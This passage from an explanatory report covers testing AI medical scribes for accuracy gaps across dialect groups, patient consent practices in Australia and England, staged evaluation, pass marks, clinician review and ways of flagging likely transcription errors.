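| Gap in word error rate (WER) between key groups | 10 percentage points | Fix the problem and retest before continued use |
| Largest gap across gender, dialect and accent groups | 15 points | Pause expansion to the affected patients and fix the problem |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group divided by accuracy for the best-served | At least 0.90 | Review and fix before relying on transcripts for the affected group |

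CHAI stresses that these limits are reference points for organisations to adjust, and that nobody has established a universal clinical cut-off. The limits can also give different results, since a 12-point gap between two dialect groups breaches the first but not the second.

The limits are also loose. A system with a WER of 5% for mainstream speakers and 14% for dialect speakers would pass all three tests, with a gap of 9 points and an accuracy ratio of 86/95, or 0.905, despite making nearly three times as many errors for dialect speakers. CHAI does ask organisations to report the ratio of error rates as well, and to review any group whose rate is materially higher. Whisper's transcripts of the New York home visits were nearly useless, with a WER of 72% for white patients and 75% for Black patients, but they would easily pass both gap limits and only narrowly fail the accuracy ratio test.

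CHAI sets separate limits for errors in the notes. Drafts should contain well under three potentially harmful errors per case, the average researchers found in a simulation, and any such error in a signed note should trigger a safety review. But CHAI does not ask for these counts by group. If dialect speakers make up 12% of consultations and their drafts average five harmful errors, while everyone else's average one, the overall average is about 1.5 and the hospital would still meet the limit.

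### Consent and refusal

Accuracy tests are of little use to patients who don't know that software is transcribing what they say. Digital Rights Watch looked for the privacy policies of 60 Australian medical providers that appeared to use scribes, many of them named as customers on vendors' websites. Only four policies explained the scribe, and 13 providers had published no policy. The sample was not random, but a provider that a vendor advertises as a customer has little excuse for leaving the scribe out of its policy.

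Some clinics treated consent as a formality. According to one waiting-room poster, patients gave consent by reading it. A father learned that a scribe was recording his young son's appointment only when the GP began saying things that didn't seem meant for him, yet the note recorded that he had agreed.

Patients who refuse an AI scribe can be turned away. A Melbourne psychiatrist told new patients who would not accept one to get a referral elsewhere, and one clinic's booking page would not let patients continue without consenting. Digital Rights Watch calls the psychiatrist's practice unlawful because consent under Australian privacy law has to be voluntary. It gives only a few examples, which don't show how common it is to turn patients away.

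In England, by contrast, Healthwatch notes that NHS staff do not need opt-in consent, because the scribe supports the patient's direct care, but that national guidance says they should tell the patient at the start. One patient found out afterwards that the surgery's website had offered an opt-out, and would have told the GP less had they known. Participants in a public dialogue wanted to be told and to be able to opt out, especially in sensitive consultations, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026).

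Some Aboriginal patients may say yes to a direct question to be polite, so a quick "Is this okay with you?" is a poor way to ask for their consent. A trainer at a multicultural health centre told Digital Rights Watch that informed consent is "not just someone nodding because they don't quite understand the question". A clinic could have an Aboriginal health worker explain the scribe before the appointment, and offer a consultation without it as an ordinary choice.

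### Five stages, and what should stop each one

Health services have rarely published the evidence a cautious buyer would want. Ekstrom (2026), in *A Framework for Comprehensive Evaluation of AI Clinical Documentation*, looked at six peer-reviewed reports of AI scribes in routine use and found none that analysed results by language and demographic group. She chose the reports as illustrations and assessed them without a second reviewer, and some organisations may have done such analyses privately. A service can make up for this missing evidence by testing a tool in stages, each exposing patients to slightly more risk than the last.

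| Stage | Evidence it produces | Result that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's results | Error rates by group, for the version on sale | The vendor's own figures breach the pass mark, or it refuses independent testing |
| Local recordings | Errors in transcripts and notes for the clinic's own dialects | Too many critical errors in any group |
| Silent running | Errors in real consultations, beside the doctor's usual notes | Drafts clearly worse than doctors' own notes for any group |
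| Limited pilot | Errors that remain after doctors have checked the drafts | A critical error in a signed note, until the clinic has investigated it |
| Rollout | Results after each update; complaints and refusals by group | A failed retest, or a group of patients staying away |

**Vendor's results.** Ekstrom wants vendors to publish performance by group as a routine condition of deployment. The buyer should also ask how many people were in each group, whether they spoke naturally or read aloud, and which speech recognition model the product uses. The model's name may be hard to get, since none of the six Australian vendors that Digital Rights Watch reviewed had made it public. If a vendor has no results for Aboriginal English, the buyer can still consider the product but can't skip testing it. Rejecting all such products would rule out nearly every scribe, because nobody seems to have published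 an error rate for the dialect.

The clinic tests the scribe on local recordings of its own acted consultations, plus a few real ones that patients have agreed to share. Ekstrom suggests checking the word error rate by language, accent and dialect, then whether the software has attributed words to the right speaker, then what the note leaves out. Checking in this order also shows where in the process a gap between groups begins. If the results are inconclusive, the clinic should test more speakers before passing the tool.

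A health service should require a silent trial. The scribe listens to real consultations, with consent, while the doctor writes the note as usual and never sees the scribe's draft. Two reviewers then compare both notes with a recording. They check the doctor's note too because doctors also forget things. If 9% of doctors' notes for dialect speakers contain a critical error and 9% of the scribe's drafts do too, the drafts are no worse, at least before anyone corrects them.

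Most scribe vendors say they discard the audio as soon as they have transcribed it, so the clinic will need to make its own recording and store it securely. It also needs a rule for what happens if a reviewer hears something urgent that the doctor missed. The rule should require telling the doctor, even if the trial is meant to be silent.

The next step is a limited pilot, in which a few doctors use the drafts for real notes. NHS England allows pilots to run for at most four months, and its other requirements still apply. Four doctors who each see 20 patients a day would hold about 6,400 consultations in 16 weeks. If 12% were with dialect speakers, that would be about 770, enough for the clinic to compare recordings with 300 signed notes for dialect speakers and 300 for other patients.

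The health service needs to retest whenever the vendor changes the model, since updates can make recognition worse for minority accents. In its letter, NHS England asks boards to secure contract rights to address performance "at AI model update milestones". The contract should require notice of each change, and allow the clinic to return to the old version or end the contract without a penalty if the new version fails. The clinic can keep its test recordings and replay them after each update. NHS England also wants organisations to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

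### A pass mark with two limits

A limit on critical errors in every group protects patients from a scribe that is bad for everyone, while a limit on the gap between groups shows when one group bears most of the risk. For example, a clinic might require that no more than 10% of drafts in any group contain a critical error, and that the gap between groups be no more than 5 percentage points.

| Scribe | Mainstream speakers | Dialect speakers | 10% limit in every group | 5-point limit on the gap |
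|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8% | Pass | Fail |
| B | 14% | 15% | Fail | Pass |
| C | 8% | 9% | Pass | Pass |

Only C passes both tests, but A is better for both groups, so a clinic that chose C for fairness would make everyone's notes worse. The two limits should therefore have different consequences. If a scribe exceeds the error limit for a group, the clinic should not use it for that group. If it exceeds only the limit on the gap between groups, the vendor should have to improve it by a fixed date, and notes for the patients it serves worse should get extra checks until then. This is close to CHAI's approach, in which a gap leads to repair and retesting.

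As with an equivalence margin, the upper end of the confidence interval has to stay within each limit. If 9 of 150 notes contain a critical error, the observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, so the scribe has not yet met a 10% limit. If 18 of 300 notes contain one, the observed rate is still 6%, but the interval is about 4% to 9%, so the scribe meets the limit. These intervals assume that each note is for a different patient.

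These limits apply to drafts. For signed notes, CHAI's target is zero known clinically significant errors, but a clinic that never checks signed notes against recordings will know of none. The 10% and 5 points are only examples. Silent running can show how often doctors' own notes contain errors, and that rate is a more defensible starting point for the pass mark than a round number.

### Is the doctor's check enough?

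Britain leaves most scribes unregulated on the assumption that a clinician will read and correct every draft. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates object to relying on clinicians to judge products that nobody has trained them to assess.

The check catches some errors, as the research on dictated notes showed, but others still get through. The Next Web describes a scribe's note that recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Another note left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Healthwatch England warned that such mistakes may stay in the record unless the patient notices them.

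Even if doctors catch most of the errors in drafts, dialect speakers can still be worse off than mainstream speakers. Suppose 30 in 100 drafts for dialect speakers contain a critical error, compared with 10 in 100 for mainstream speakers. If doctors catch 80% of the errors in both groups, six drafts with errors remain for dialect speakers and two for mainstream speakers, so dialect speakers still face three times the risk. If doctors catch only 60% of the dialect speakers' errors because they misheard the same words as the software, 12 remain instead of six. There seems to be no published figure for how the catch rate differs by dialect.

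It is also unclear how much doctors trust a draft because a machine produced it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Ekstrom notes that the evidence for this bias in health care comes from tools that make recommendations, and that nobody knows how it applies to a draft of the whole consultation.

A clinic can measure this before the pilot by planting errors, such as a wrong side or a missing "not", in drafts of acted consultations and asking the doctors who held the consultations to review them at their normal speed. If the doctors catch 18 of 20 errors with mainstream speakers and 12 of 20 with dialect speakers, the clinic should not count on their review to close the gap. CHAI recommends using audit logs to confirm that a clinician has reviewed every note. The logs are worth keeping, but a recorded click on "approve" doesn't prove that the person read the note.

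Liability gives doctors a reason to be careful. GPs told Digital Rights Watch that their insurers would not cover malpractice resulting from a scribe's errors. But a doctor can't correct an error she doesn't recognise, and she can't check the audio once the vendor has deleted it.

### Flagging passages on which systems disagree

Software could highlight the passages most likely to be wrong, for example by running the recording through two or three speech recognition systems and marking where their transcripts differ. If one transcript has "Thursday night" and another has "Tuesday night", the doctor sees the day highlighted and can ask the man with stomach pain before he leaves.

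As early as 1997, Jonathan Fiscus of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described ROVER, a program that aligns transcripts from several speech recognition systems and chooses each word by vote. For a medical note, flagging a disagreement is safer than settling it by vote, because two systems trained mostly on mainstream speech could outvote a third that had transcribed a dialect word correctly.

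This method is weak because systems often make the same mistake. Appen's seven systems all got "hyponatremia" wrong in the same way, so comparing them would not have caught the error. Shared mistakes may be especially common with dialects, because systems with similar gaps in their training data are likely to mishear the same vowels. Two products may even use the same underlying model, and a buyer can't rule that out while vendors keep their models secret.

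Disagreement should therefore count as a warning, though passages without it may still be wrong. A tester can use the recordings already collected to measure how useful the warnings are. Suppose the scribe makes 40 critical transcription errors with dialect speakers, 28 of them in flagged passages, and 20 with mainstream speakers, 18 of them flagged. The method has caught 70% of the errors with dialect speakers, missing 12, and 90% of those with mainstream speakers, missing two. The tester should also count the flags in each note. A doctor who sees 30 highlighted phrases for every Aboriginal patient and three for everyone else may soon stop reading the highlights or start to see Aboriginal patients as a nuisance.

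Each extra system also adds cost, and another company may receive the patient's voice. Running the comparison on the clinic's own computers would avoid sending it elsewhere.

### Delay, or a second tier of care

While a health service tests a scribe, its clinicians go without the time the tool would save, which varies. Ekstrom cites a rollout at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, that saved more than 7,000 physicians nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks, or less than 15 minutes a week for each physician. A study of five American academic health systems also found only modest savings. A delay of a few months for testing therefore seems acceptable for most clinics, though a doctor who spends every evening finishing notes may reasonably disagree.

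If a scribe passes for mainstream speakers and fails for dialect speakers, the clinic could withhold it from everyone, which denies most patients a tool that works for them. It could use it for everyone and accept that some records will be less safe. Or it could use it only for mainstream speakers, whose doctors could then listen without typing, while dialect speakers' doctors would still have to type during the consultation.

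Using the scribe only where it has passed is usually the least bad of these options, but staff who guess a patient's dialect from their appearance or a few words will make mistakes and cause offence. It would be better to tell every patient what the test found and let each one choose. Patients who decline would then be among everyone else seen without a scribe, rather than in a group the clinic has singled out by dialect. The exemption should also have an end date, or the vendor will have little reason to improve the tool for the dialects it failed on.

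The clinic can give the time it saves to the patients who lose out. One of CHAI's benchmarks for a useful scribe is a saving of at least 0.9 minutes per appointment. In a clinic with 100 appointments a week, 12 of them with dialect speakers, the other 88 would save about 79 minutes, which is more than six extra minutes for each of the 12. With Kaiser's smaller savings, each would get about one extra minute, so a clinic should measure its own saving before promising extra time.

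The calculation is different at an Aboriginal community-controlled health service, where most patients may speak the dialect that the scribe mishears. The scribe would save time in few consultations, so there would be little saved time to share. Such a service has good reason to leave the scribe off until a vendor can show that it works.
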